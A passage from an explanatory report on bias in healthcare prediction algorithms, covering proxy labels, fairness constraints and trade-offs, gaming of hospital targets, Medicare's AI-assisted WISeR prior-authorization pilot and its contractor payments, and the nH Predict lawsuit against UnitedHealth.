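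Developers can also retrain the model on labels they have deliberately made incorrect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed different proportions of the women's positive labels to negative in chest X-ray training data, then tested the models on the original labels. With no labels changed, the share of real cases the model found differed by 1 percentage point between men and women. The gap was 9 points when 20 percent of the women's positive labels were changed, and 48 points when all of them were.

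Mislabelling a disadvantaged group in the same way in an employment dataset raised the gap only from 5 points to 9. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a model can infer the group from its inputs. A model can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, so it can learn to treat women differently, whereas the employment data give only a weak indication of race. They also found that leaving the disadvantaged group out of training usually did less damage than mislabelling it. A developer who suspects a label error may therefore make things worse by collecting more records with the same error.

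The analysis depends on the range of errors people consider. If everyone assumes that country patients' costs are at most 0.10 too low, the tool will look acceptable however large the true error is.

### Which test catches which fault

All of these tests come before any trial and before silent running, in which a tool produces scores that staff don't see. A hospital that buys a finished tool can run most of the tests itself, but it needs the developer's help to compare candidate labels or retrain the model.

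| Test | What it requires | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measure of need | Scores and a measure from outside the model | One group is sicker than another at the same score | A bias that the measure shares with the label |
| Discriminant validity test | Scores and at least two recorded outcomes | The score predicts something else as well as its goal, or better | A moderate error that affects one group |
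| AEquity | A small sample with several candidate labels | A label selects a more varied set of patients in one group | Groups that are equally varied but not equally ill |
| Changed details | Access to the model and realistic cases | The answer depends on wording, insurance or language | A wrong label |
| Chart review | A few hundred charts and clinicians' time | Patients in need whom the tool passed over | Illness that nobody wrote down |
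| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range of label errors | A result that depends on the label being nearly right | Errors outside the assumed range |

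## Changing the target, the inputs or the objective

If a hospital's score fails one of these tests, the easiest fix is often to train the model on a different label, using the same data and software.

### A new label for the same records

Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the records from their 2019 study. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The inputs were the same each time and left out race. One model predicted total cost in the next year, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and another predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each model ranked in the top 3 percent:

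| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital switched its model from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions, the selected patients would have about a quarter less spending and 40 percent more illness, and the share of Black patients would nearly double. For a hospital that wants to save money, the relevant measure is avoidable costs. The chronic-conditions model identifies patients with high avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model, and the avoidable-cost model does better than both. The total-cost model is best only at identifying patients with high total costs.

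Each model naturally does best on its own label, and the experiment doesn't show whether patients chosen by one model would end up healthier than those chosen by another.

The researchers and the score's maker next tried a compromise, an index that combined health and cost. They changed only the label, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients in the maker's national data fell from 48,772 to 7,758, the 84 percent reduction mentioned earlier. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias without special statistical techniques, though doing so takes a good knowledge of the medicine and time to experiment.

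### A label that comes from patients

Cost and diagnosis labels both come from clinic and insurer records. Research on knee arthritis shows what can change when the label comes from patients instead. Black patients in the United States report much worse knee pain than White patients, and the standard X-ray grade explains little of the difference. The cause might lie outside the knee, for example in stress. The grade might also miss something inside the knee, since doctors developed it decades ago with White British patients.

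To find out, researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. These people had also answered a questionnaire about how much each knee hurt during everyday activities, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict the resulting pain score from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 images from the other 1,295 for testing.

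On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Among patients given the same grade by a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, it was 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43 percent. The score also accounted for twice as much of the gap between richer and poorer patients as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education. A natural conclusion, given in National Academies slides on the study, is that the pain is in the knee if software can predict it from a picture of the knee.

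The network did this better when its training data was more varied. When the researchers removed all the Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement, since patients with worse X-ray grades are more likely to have one. In a simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11 to 22 percent. Nobody has tested whether the extra patients would do well after surgery. The network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using.

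*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the network as a new kind of tool that researchers built to remedy a disparity. Few hospitals could copy it soon. According to slides from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays with the patient's own account of the pain are much harder to find. A hospital that wants this kind of label would have to start asking patients now and wait until it has enough answers.

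### Leaving some inputs out

If no better label is available, developers can still change the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding information can make a model worse when the label is a biased proxy. Developers usually include everything they have because they assume more information can't hurt.

Let Y be the true outcome, such as illness, and Y′ the proxy, such as cost. X stands for the inputs already in the model and Z for one more input that the developers might add. Covariance (Cov) is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Assume that adding Z changes the predictions, and does so in a straight line. Leaving Z out then gives a smaller average squared error for the true outcome if either of these holds, on average, among patients with the same X:

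Cov(Y, Z | X) = 0

or

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

For example, suppose two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, but one lives next to the hospital and the other an hour away. The nearby patient will probably have higher bills next year. The distant patient received three diagnoses despite rarely seeing a doctor, so they may well have other, unrecorded illnesses. Living nearby is therefore associated with higher cost but less illness, so the model should not include distance from the hospital as an input.

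Suppose the nearby patient's true need is 4.8 and the distant patient's is 5.2 on some common scale. A cost model that includes distance predicts 5.5 and 4.5, an error of 0.7 for each patient. Without distance, the model predicts 5.0 for both, an error of 0.2 for each.

An input can make predictions worse even when the signs agree. If the nearby patient's need were 5.1 and the distant patient's 4.9, the model without distance would still be more accurate, with an error of 0.1 for each patient instead of 0.4. In this example, distance improves the predictions only if the true gap in need is more than half as large as the predicted gap. But if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to anything else, the usual advice holds and more inputs generally help.

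The same reasoning helps explain an earlier result from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. They cut a cost model's inputs from 150 to 128 by removing past spending and demographic details, and the smaller model found more high-need patients (those with at least three chronic conditions the following year) whatever the size of the programme.

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the true outcome. Developers can calculate how an input relates to cost, but they usually have no data on how it relates to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of patients, too few to train a model but enough to compare sets of inputs. A hospital that has already paid for a chart review could use the results for this comparison.

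### When adding race helps

Leaving out demographic details can also make a tool worse. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied predictions of bowel cancer, for which family history is a known risk factor. Their data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited at community health centres in the south-eastern United States, of whom 69 percent were Black.

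Of the Black participants, 5.9 percent reported a family history of bowel cancer, compared with 8.4 percent of the White participants, although a slightly higher proportion of the Black participants developed the disease within ten years. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history. After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. A "no" on the form is less reassuring if the patient's parents never had access to a doctor who could have diagnosed them.

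A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and this one underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When the researchers added race and let the weight on family history differ between the groups, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. The model barely improved at separating people who got cancer from those who did not, moving from 0.606 to 0.613, where guessing scores 0.5. The adjustment therefore made a real difference to who would be offered screening, but the model was weak with or without it.

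Adding race to a cost model has the opposite effect. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) tested this on the same synthetic patient data. Without race in the model, White patients at the threshold for a doctor's review cost more than Black patients with the same score, which looks like an error to correct. Adding race made the costs equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model predicted lower costs for Black patients and so gave them lower scores.

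The label in the cancer study was sound because it came largely from cancer registries and death records, but one of the inputs was faulty. In the cost model, the label itself was faulty, and including race helped the model reproduce that fault. A developer should therefore check the label before deciding whether to include race.

### Choosing the patients whom the programme can help

Even a perfect measure of illness may be the wrong target for selecting patients, because those with the greatest need may not benefit the most.

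The assumption is weakest for the sickest patients. Someone with end-stage heart failure may keep returning to hospital whatever a nurse says on the phone, while a call about a missed prescription could keep a healthier patient out of hospital. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about Impact Pro, the cost-based score, suggesting that preventive care may work better before patients become high-risk.

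They also criticise a proposal by a group of economists to ration hip and knee replacements using predictions of who will die within a year of surgery. The economists calculated that applying this to the riskiest 10 percent of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 operations for people who would have survived, or nearly four for each futile one avoided. The model also treats patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally, although some recover far more slowly than others.

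Past treatment can make the patients who benefit most from it look low-risk. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. These patients did well because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have denied it to patients who needed it.

To predict benefit, a hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients with and without the programme, but it sees only one of these outcomes for each person. The safest approach is to assign places at random. In the earlier example, a nurse's calls cut the risk of admission from 40 to 38 percent for very sick patients and from 20 to 10 percent for moderately sick ones. A trial with 1,000 patients of each kind, half of whom get calls, would typically find that the calls reduce risk by 8 percentage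 points more for the moderately sick, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 15.5. So it takes 2,000 patients just to tell two broad groups apart, and a score that ranks individuals would need many more. Wang and colleagues add that the results may not apply in another setting, and that some outcomes take years to appear. They support their argument with examples and did not run a trial comparing selection by risk with selection by benefit.

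The choice of outcome also matters. Ruth, the invented patient who was breathless all spring, had no hospital admissions for a nurse to prevent. If a nurse had called and arranged transport, Ruth would have gone into hospital, and a model that defined benefit as fewer admissions would have counted the call as harmful.

People may also object to a benefit score on other grounds. A proposed US system for allocating donor kidneys would have used a model to favour the patients predicted to gain the most years of life. The proposal failed partly because the model was inaccurate. Given two patients, it wrongly predicted which would live longer about 32 percent of the time. Critics also worried that the system would weaken patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

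### Several goals at once

A hospital may want to prevent as many admissions as possible and also to reach patients in remote places. In an invented example, a team of nurses has 600 hours for home visits. A visit takes one hour in town and three in the country, because of the driving. In each area, visiting the 100 patients who would benefit most prevents 20 admissions. The next 100 visits prevent 14, and the hundreds after that prevent 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each row of this table uses all 600 hours:

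| Country share of visits | Visits in town | Visits in the country | Admissions prevented in town | Admissions prevented in the country | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| 25% | 300 | 100 | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| 40% | 200 | 133 | 34 | 25 | 59 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 34 | 34 |

Plotting the total number of admissions prevented against the country share gives a trade-off curve, which peaks at 25 percent. Moving from there to an even split prevents 7 more admissions in the country but 15 fewer in town, a net loss of 8. Managers can read this loss off the curve, but they have to judge for themselves whether the even split is worth it.

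They can put their choice into the software in two ways. One is to use weights. If each admission prevented in the country counts double, the 40 percent plan scores highest, with 34 + 2 × 24.7, or about 83 points. The combined index of health and cost works the same way. But it can be hard to control the result with weights. Here, any weight between about 1.7 and 3 gives the 40 percent plan, but just above 3 the best country share jumps to more than 60 percent.

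The other way to change the objective is to add a constraint, such as "prevent as many admissions as possible, provided that half the visits are in the country". This guarantees the even split but prevents eight fewer admissions. A constraint is easier to explain to the public, but people can't see how many fewer admissions it prevents unless someone draws the trade-off curve.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, asked members of the public to choose a point on such a curve. In their example, a hypothetical city pays for rides to court, and rides for Black residents cost more because they live further from the courthouse. The most efficient plan gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents and kept 730 people out of jail, compared with 710 under an even split. Of the 144 people polled, 19 percent chose the most efficient plan, and the even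 split was the most popular. People might choose differently for medical care, and a hospital would also have to decide whom to ask.

### When fairness rules harm the people they should protect

Computer scientists have proposed many formal fairness constraints. Some bar a tool from using race as an input, some require it to select the same share of every group, and some require it to have the same error rate in every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that all of these can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

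In one example, researchers studied diabetes screening using a national survey of about 18,000 adults. Following earlier research, they assumed that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk of having diabetes is above 1.5 percent. Asian patients tend to develop diabetes at a lower body weight than White patients, so a model that used only age and body mass index underestimated their risk. Under that model, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of White patients would have had one that was likely to do them more harm than good.

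With race in the model and the same 1.5 percent threshold for everyone, the hospital would screen 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of White patients. To equalise these shares without changing the total number of screenings, it would have to lower the threshold to about 1 percent for White patients and raise it to about 2.5 percent for Asian patients. It would then screen a White patient with a 1.2 percent risk but not an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk. Requiring the tool to miss the same share of diabetes cases in both groups leads to almost the same pair of thresholds.

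One reply is that some rules are worth keeping regardless of the harm they cause. A person may think it wrong in itself to treat patients differently by race, or may worry that a formula containing race will encourage false beliefs about biology. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this view defensible, and ask only that people who hold it acknowledge the harm to patients. They also note that using race explicitly often attracts heightened legal scrutiny in the United States.

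The diabetes example depends on having a good label. Everyone in the survey had a blood test, so the researchers knew who was ill. When they trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was among its inputs. When the label is biased, a fairness constraint may bring decisions closer to the truth, and Mhasawade and colleagues cite research that uses constraints for this purpose. In the town-and-country example, both groups had the same needs but country patients had lower bills. Requiring the programme to take 10 percent of each group would have selected exactly the right people.

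But that works only because the two groups were equally ill. At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients were sicker on average and made up 12 percent of the sample. Selecting the same share of each group would have given them 12 percent of the automatic places, fewer than the 17.7 percent they got from the biased score. A hospital has to know how need differs between groups before it can choose a sensible constraint, and with that knowledge it may be able to correct the label directly.

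### When to withdraw a tool

Sometimes no repair is good enough. Epic said its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Researchers measured 0.63 in a 2021 hospital study. After that study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the single version meant for all hospitals.

Wang and colleagues would go much further. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for any system that uses machine learning to predict people's futures and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. They raise seven objections to such systems, one of them the gap between target and goal, and apply them to eight tools, including Impact Pro. Some of the objections would remain even with a perfect label. For example, a patient who doesn't get a nurse's call can't find out why, and explaining every decision and hearing every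 appeal would take up much of the time the software saves. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show that a tool is harmless before anyone uses it.

It seems right to put the burden of proof on developers, since they have the data. The general conclusion is less convincing for care programmes. For Impact Pro, Wang and colleagues have direct evidence for two of the seven objections and only partial evidence for the rest. They accept that a tool that offers opportunities, such as extra care, needs less justification than one that imposes burdens, such as detention before trial, and that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. In the 2019 study, the patients who enrolled, mostly on their doctors' judgement, had fewer chronic conditions than those a model that predicted cost would have picked. Leaving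 the choice to doctors without the score might therefore have missed even more sick people.

A hospital should withdraw a tool if it can't find a label close to the stated goal, or if a simpler method finds the right patients about as well. Wang and colleagues suggest two such methods. One is a rule based on categories, like the early rationing of COVID-19 vaccines by age and occupation, which people could understand and argue about. The other is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Ruth's health system could combine them by offering calls to anyone over 65 with two serious chronic conditions, and drawing lots if too many people qualified. Ruth would qualify without having been to hospital. The patients who lost the draw would also be a fair comparison group, which the health system would need to find out whom the calls help.

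## Checking who is paid for what

A tool can have a good label, pass every test and still lead to bad decisions if the people who use it earn more from errors in one direction. If an insurer paid a company for each operation it refused, the company would have a reason to refuse some necessary ones, even if its software recognised unnecessary operations perfectly. An auditor therefore has to check the payments and targets that apply to a tool's users as well as the tool's predictions. Much of what researchers know about the effects of such payments and targets comes from health targets that had nothing to do with AI.

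### Targets that hospitals met on paper

In 2009 New Zealand's government told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. Tim Tenbensel and colleagues studied four hospitals and reported in 2020 that the target brought real improvements at first. Gaming then grew at all four. Staff recorded stays as ending before they did, or moved patients who were nearing the limit to a short-stay unit, where their time no longer counted towards the target. Nobody outside the hospitals checked the recorded times. The researchers attributed the worst gaming to senior managers' strategies more than to the motives of frontline staff.

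A short-stay unit can also be the right place for a patient who needs watching overnight, so the move alone proves nothing. An auditor would have to check whether the total hours spent in the emergency department and the unit fell.

Pain scores are a harder case. From the mid-1990s, American pain specialists urged nurses to ask patients to rate their pain and to treat the answer as a "fifth vital sign". The aim was reasonable, because doctors often left pain untreated, but an opioid was often the quickest way to lower the score. In October 2012 Medicare began tying a small part of hospitals' pay to a patient survey that included questions about pain control. Many doctors complained that this pushed them to prescribe opioids. Medicare later dropped those questions from the payment formula, though it said it knew of no study linking the scores to prescribing. The payments are unlikely to be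 the main cause of the rise in opioid prescribing, which started in the 1990s and peaked in 2012, the year the payments began. The pain-score campaign and the drug companies' marketing both came much earlier.

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to US hospitals, now by up to 3 percent, if more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Readmissions for the first conditions covered (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) fell from 21.5 percent in 2007 to 17.8 percent in 2015. Hospitals can lower the rate by planning discharges better, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them "under observation", neither of which Medicare counts as an admission. Some of the fall may not have happened. Christopher Ody and colleagues calculated in 2019 that about half of it came from a change in claim forms. The change let hospitals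 list more diagnoses, which made their patients look sicker and raised their expected readmissions.

In 2018, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues analysed about 8 million Medicare hospital stays and found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster than the earlier trend once the penalties began, by about 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.4 for pneumonia, but not for heart attack. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. Rohan Khera and colleagues, using similar data, found that deaths after heart failure were already rising before the law and did not speed up because of it. The penalties applied to most large hospitals at once, so neither team had a good comparison group, and it is still unclear whether the penalties increased deaths. The invented discharge tool described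 earlier has the same 30-day target, so its list of outcomes includes deaths at home.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. That changed in six states on January 1, 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, technology companies now use AI and human clinicians to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Each state has one contractor. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

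Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. If they treat the patient after being refused approval, Medicare automatically denies the claim.

Tahir (2026) interviewed one affected patient, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer, for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Every three months Curry drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval, so he had to go home and make the trip again about a month later. The clinic then asked him to come back a third time to fill in a form, but he didn't go.

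The government has a serious case for the pilot. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending, and it chose services that it considers prone to fraud or of little value to patients. One of them is keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, which did no better than a sham operation in a well-known randomised trial. Patients who are spared the operation also avoid its risks. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that launched the pilot, adds that some private Medicare plans reported almost instant approvals where the coverage rules were clear, though the plans were describing their own systems.

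The savings may be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* calculates that the targeted services make up a small share of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the targeted services and most of its growth, largely because their prices rose, and prior authorization doesn't lower prices. CMS has separately changed what it pays for skin substitutes.

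### How a contractor earns money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each denial:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically pays in that area when a patient has the service. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for contractors that score at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's quality measures, 95 percent for scores from 60 to 84, and 90 percent for lower scores. A contractor earns nothing for an approval.

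CMS argues that the design discourages wrong denials. A licensed clinician has to review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer, and the contractor pays for each new review. The contractor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and loses it if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also promises regular audits and says that CMS can withhold payments or remove a contractor from the pilot.

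As an example with invented figures, suppose Medicare typically pays $4,000 for a procedure, the discount is 5 percent, and the contractor has the top quality score. Under these rules, a denial that stands earns the contractor $4,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $950. Suppose also that the first review costs the contractor $50, and a resubmission or appeal costs it another $100.

| Decision | Payment | Contractor's gain or loss | What happens to the patient |
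|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | $0 | −$50 | Gets the procedure |
| Correct denial | $950 | $900 | Avoids a procedure that would not have helped |
| Wrong denial, reversed on resubmission | $0 | −$150 | Gets the procedure late |
| Wrong denial, reversed on appeal | $0 | −$150 | Has already had the procedure, while the doctor waits for payment |
| Wrong denial that nobody challenges | $950 | $900 | Goes without a procedure that would have helped |

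The contractor earns $900 from a correct denial and the same from a wrong one that nobody challenges. With these figures, a wrong denial earns it more on average than a correct approval, unless doctors get about 90 percent of wrong denials reversed.

Even with the quality multiplier, a careless contractor can earn more than a careful one. Suppose a careful contractor reviews 10,000 requests and correctly denies 2,000 of them. It earns $1.9 million and spends $500,000 on reviews, which leaves $1.4 million. A careless contractor denies the same 2,000 and another 1,000 that it should have approved. Doctors get half of those extra denials reversed. Even with the lowest multiplier, the careless contractor is left with about $1.59 million. The extra denials stop being profitable only if doctors get about 70 percent of them reversed.

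The example leaves out the conscience of the clinicians who sign the denials and the threat of losing the contract, which would cost a company far more than a 10 percent cut. So most of the protection depends on CMS's audits and on how many doctors contest denials.

Appealing a WISeR denial is much harder than resubmitting the request, because a doctor has to provide the service, risk not being paid and wait for Medicare to deny the claim. In private Medicare plans, government inspectors found in 2018 that patients and doctors had appealed only about 1 percent of denials, and that the plans reversed 75 percent of those. In a June 2026 letter to CMS (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), House members cite the 75 percent as a sign that denials were often unfounded. But people probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the figure can't be applied to the other 99 percent. Since doctors can also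 resubmit WISeR requests, the share of all WISeR denials that are reversed may be far higher than in those plans.

Doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90 percent approved can become exempt from review, and the contractor earns nothing from their requests once they are exempt. A denial can therefore earn the contractor a payment and help keep the doctor subject to review. CMS lets contractors lower the 90 percent threshold but not raise it.

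Medicare's regular regional contractors have no such interest in the outcome, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, makes this comparison in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It also notes that Medicare already pays some other auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. Those auditors review claims that Medicare has already paid, so a wrong decision costs a doctor money but doesn't stop a patient from being treated.

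### Letters, denial rates and delays

Some of the best evidence on the pilot comes from CMS's own files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group known as EFF, sued for them in March 2026 and has since published well over a thousand pages. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors in the first three months, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, summarises:

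| Contractor and state | CMS's complaint | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said these had not affected clinical reviews |
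| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None released |

Most of these complaints concern computers and paperwork. Only the letter to Virtix includes a complaint about the denials themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because of missed 72-hour deadlines, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

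About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. It could not have earned anything from those approvals, so its records don't fit a simple account of companies seeking denials.

EFF reports that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. The numbers are high, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. Contractors can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, and doctors will have resubmitted some of those requests successfully.

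A Washington Post analysis, which the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites from EFF's lawsuit, found that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 percent after human review. The rise suggests that more than half of the requests that failed at first met the rules when a person reviewed them, although some doctors may have added missing documents in the meantime. The 92 percent approval rate in private Medicare plans nationally is a poor comparison, because CMS picked the WISeR services for being wasteful, so a good reviewer should refuse more of them.

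Nobody outside CMS and the companies knows how much of this the AI causes. An engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology hardly matters. If so, changing the software would achieve little, and the payment formula would still reward denials.

CMS told members of Congress that early reports showed decisions within one to three days. But in April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results. The hospitals aren't neutral, because they lose money when procedures are delayed, and the sample is small. CMS's own records, though, include a request that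 went unanswered for 83 days.

Part of the disagreement comes from when the wait is counted as over. The House members point out that CMS seems to count the time until the contractor decides, but a doctor also needs a tracking number to submit the claim. According to the participant guide, Medicare's computers can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. An Ohio provider complained in a feedback form of waiting more than a month and a half. The official figure can look good while the patient is still waiting, as in New Zealand's hospitals, although the hospitals stopped counting early on purpose and CMS may not have.

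### What is known about harm to patients

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, comparing the six states with others over the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and other targeted services by about 20 percent, while services outside the pilot didn't change significantly. The data also included patients who aren't in Medicare, so the fall among patients the pilot covered was probably larger.

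The pilot reduced use of the services. If the government is right about them, most of the procedures that weren't done would have helped patients little. But the study doesn't show which procedures patients needed, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges. Levin-Scherz calls the care "low value" in the title, which is true of the services as a group but may not be for the particular patients who went without them.

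Some providers and patients have reported harm. One Ohio provider wrote of patients "calling our offices crying in pain" while they waited. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot, cites Seattle Times interviews with patients in Washington. One of them waited more than two months to have a wrong denial reversed. These accounts are credible evidence that some people suffered, but not of how many. Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, or how individual patients fared.

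CMS could answer much of this. In June the House members asked it for each state's denial, appeal and reversal rates, which it had not published. CMS plans to monitor adverse events, hospital admissions and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off*. For now, the contractors' quality scores depend on speed and on accuracy, which means agreement with Medicare's coverage rules. A contractor could therefore get a perfect score without anyone finding out whether the patients it refused got better or worse.

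### The pilot in Congress

In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice that launched WISeR was legally a rule, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO reasoned that companies make decisions under the pilot using new technology and are paid in a different way, which could change which claims Medicare approves. It did not find that this had happened, and described the practical effects as unclear.

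The decision gave opponents a faster way to seek repeal. The Senate rejected their attempt in July by 50 votes to 46, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). But opposition extends beyond Democrats. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running.

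The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. On December 8, Congress was still putting together a funding bill with about $20 billion in health measures, according to *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The pilot will continue unless that bill or a later one stops it. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. An internal CMS plan from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services that CMS might add to the pilot.

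### nH Predict and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

In private Medicare plans, the insurer gains from spending less. The best-known dispute about AI in these plans concerns nH Predict, a tool that uses data from earlier, similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020.

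In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care, and that it knew the tool was wrong 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth denies this and says that the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that its doctors make coverage decisions using Medicare's rules.

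The 90 percent figure is weaker than it sounds because it covers only denials that patients appealed, and according to the complaint itself, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If 1,000 patients are denied and two appeal successfully, we learn little from them about the other 998. A reversed denial also doesn't show that the tool's estimate was wrong, since a reviewer may have denied the care for another reason.

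In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The judge let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with members, whose plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge made no finding about how the company used the tool. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* gives April 29, 2026 as the deadline for UnitedHealth to hand over tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict, though it gives the case the name of a similar suit against Humana, another insurer.

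Two other sources give reasons for concern, though neither establishes whether the lawsuit's claims are true. In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans had denied 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase could have had other causes. Citing internal documents and former employees, the health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted.

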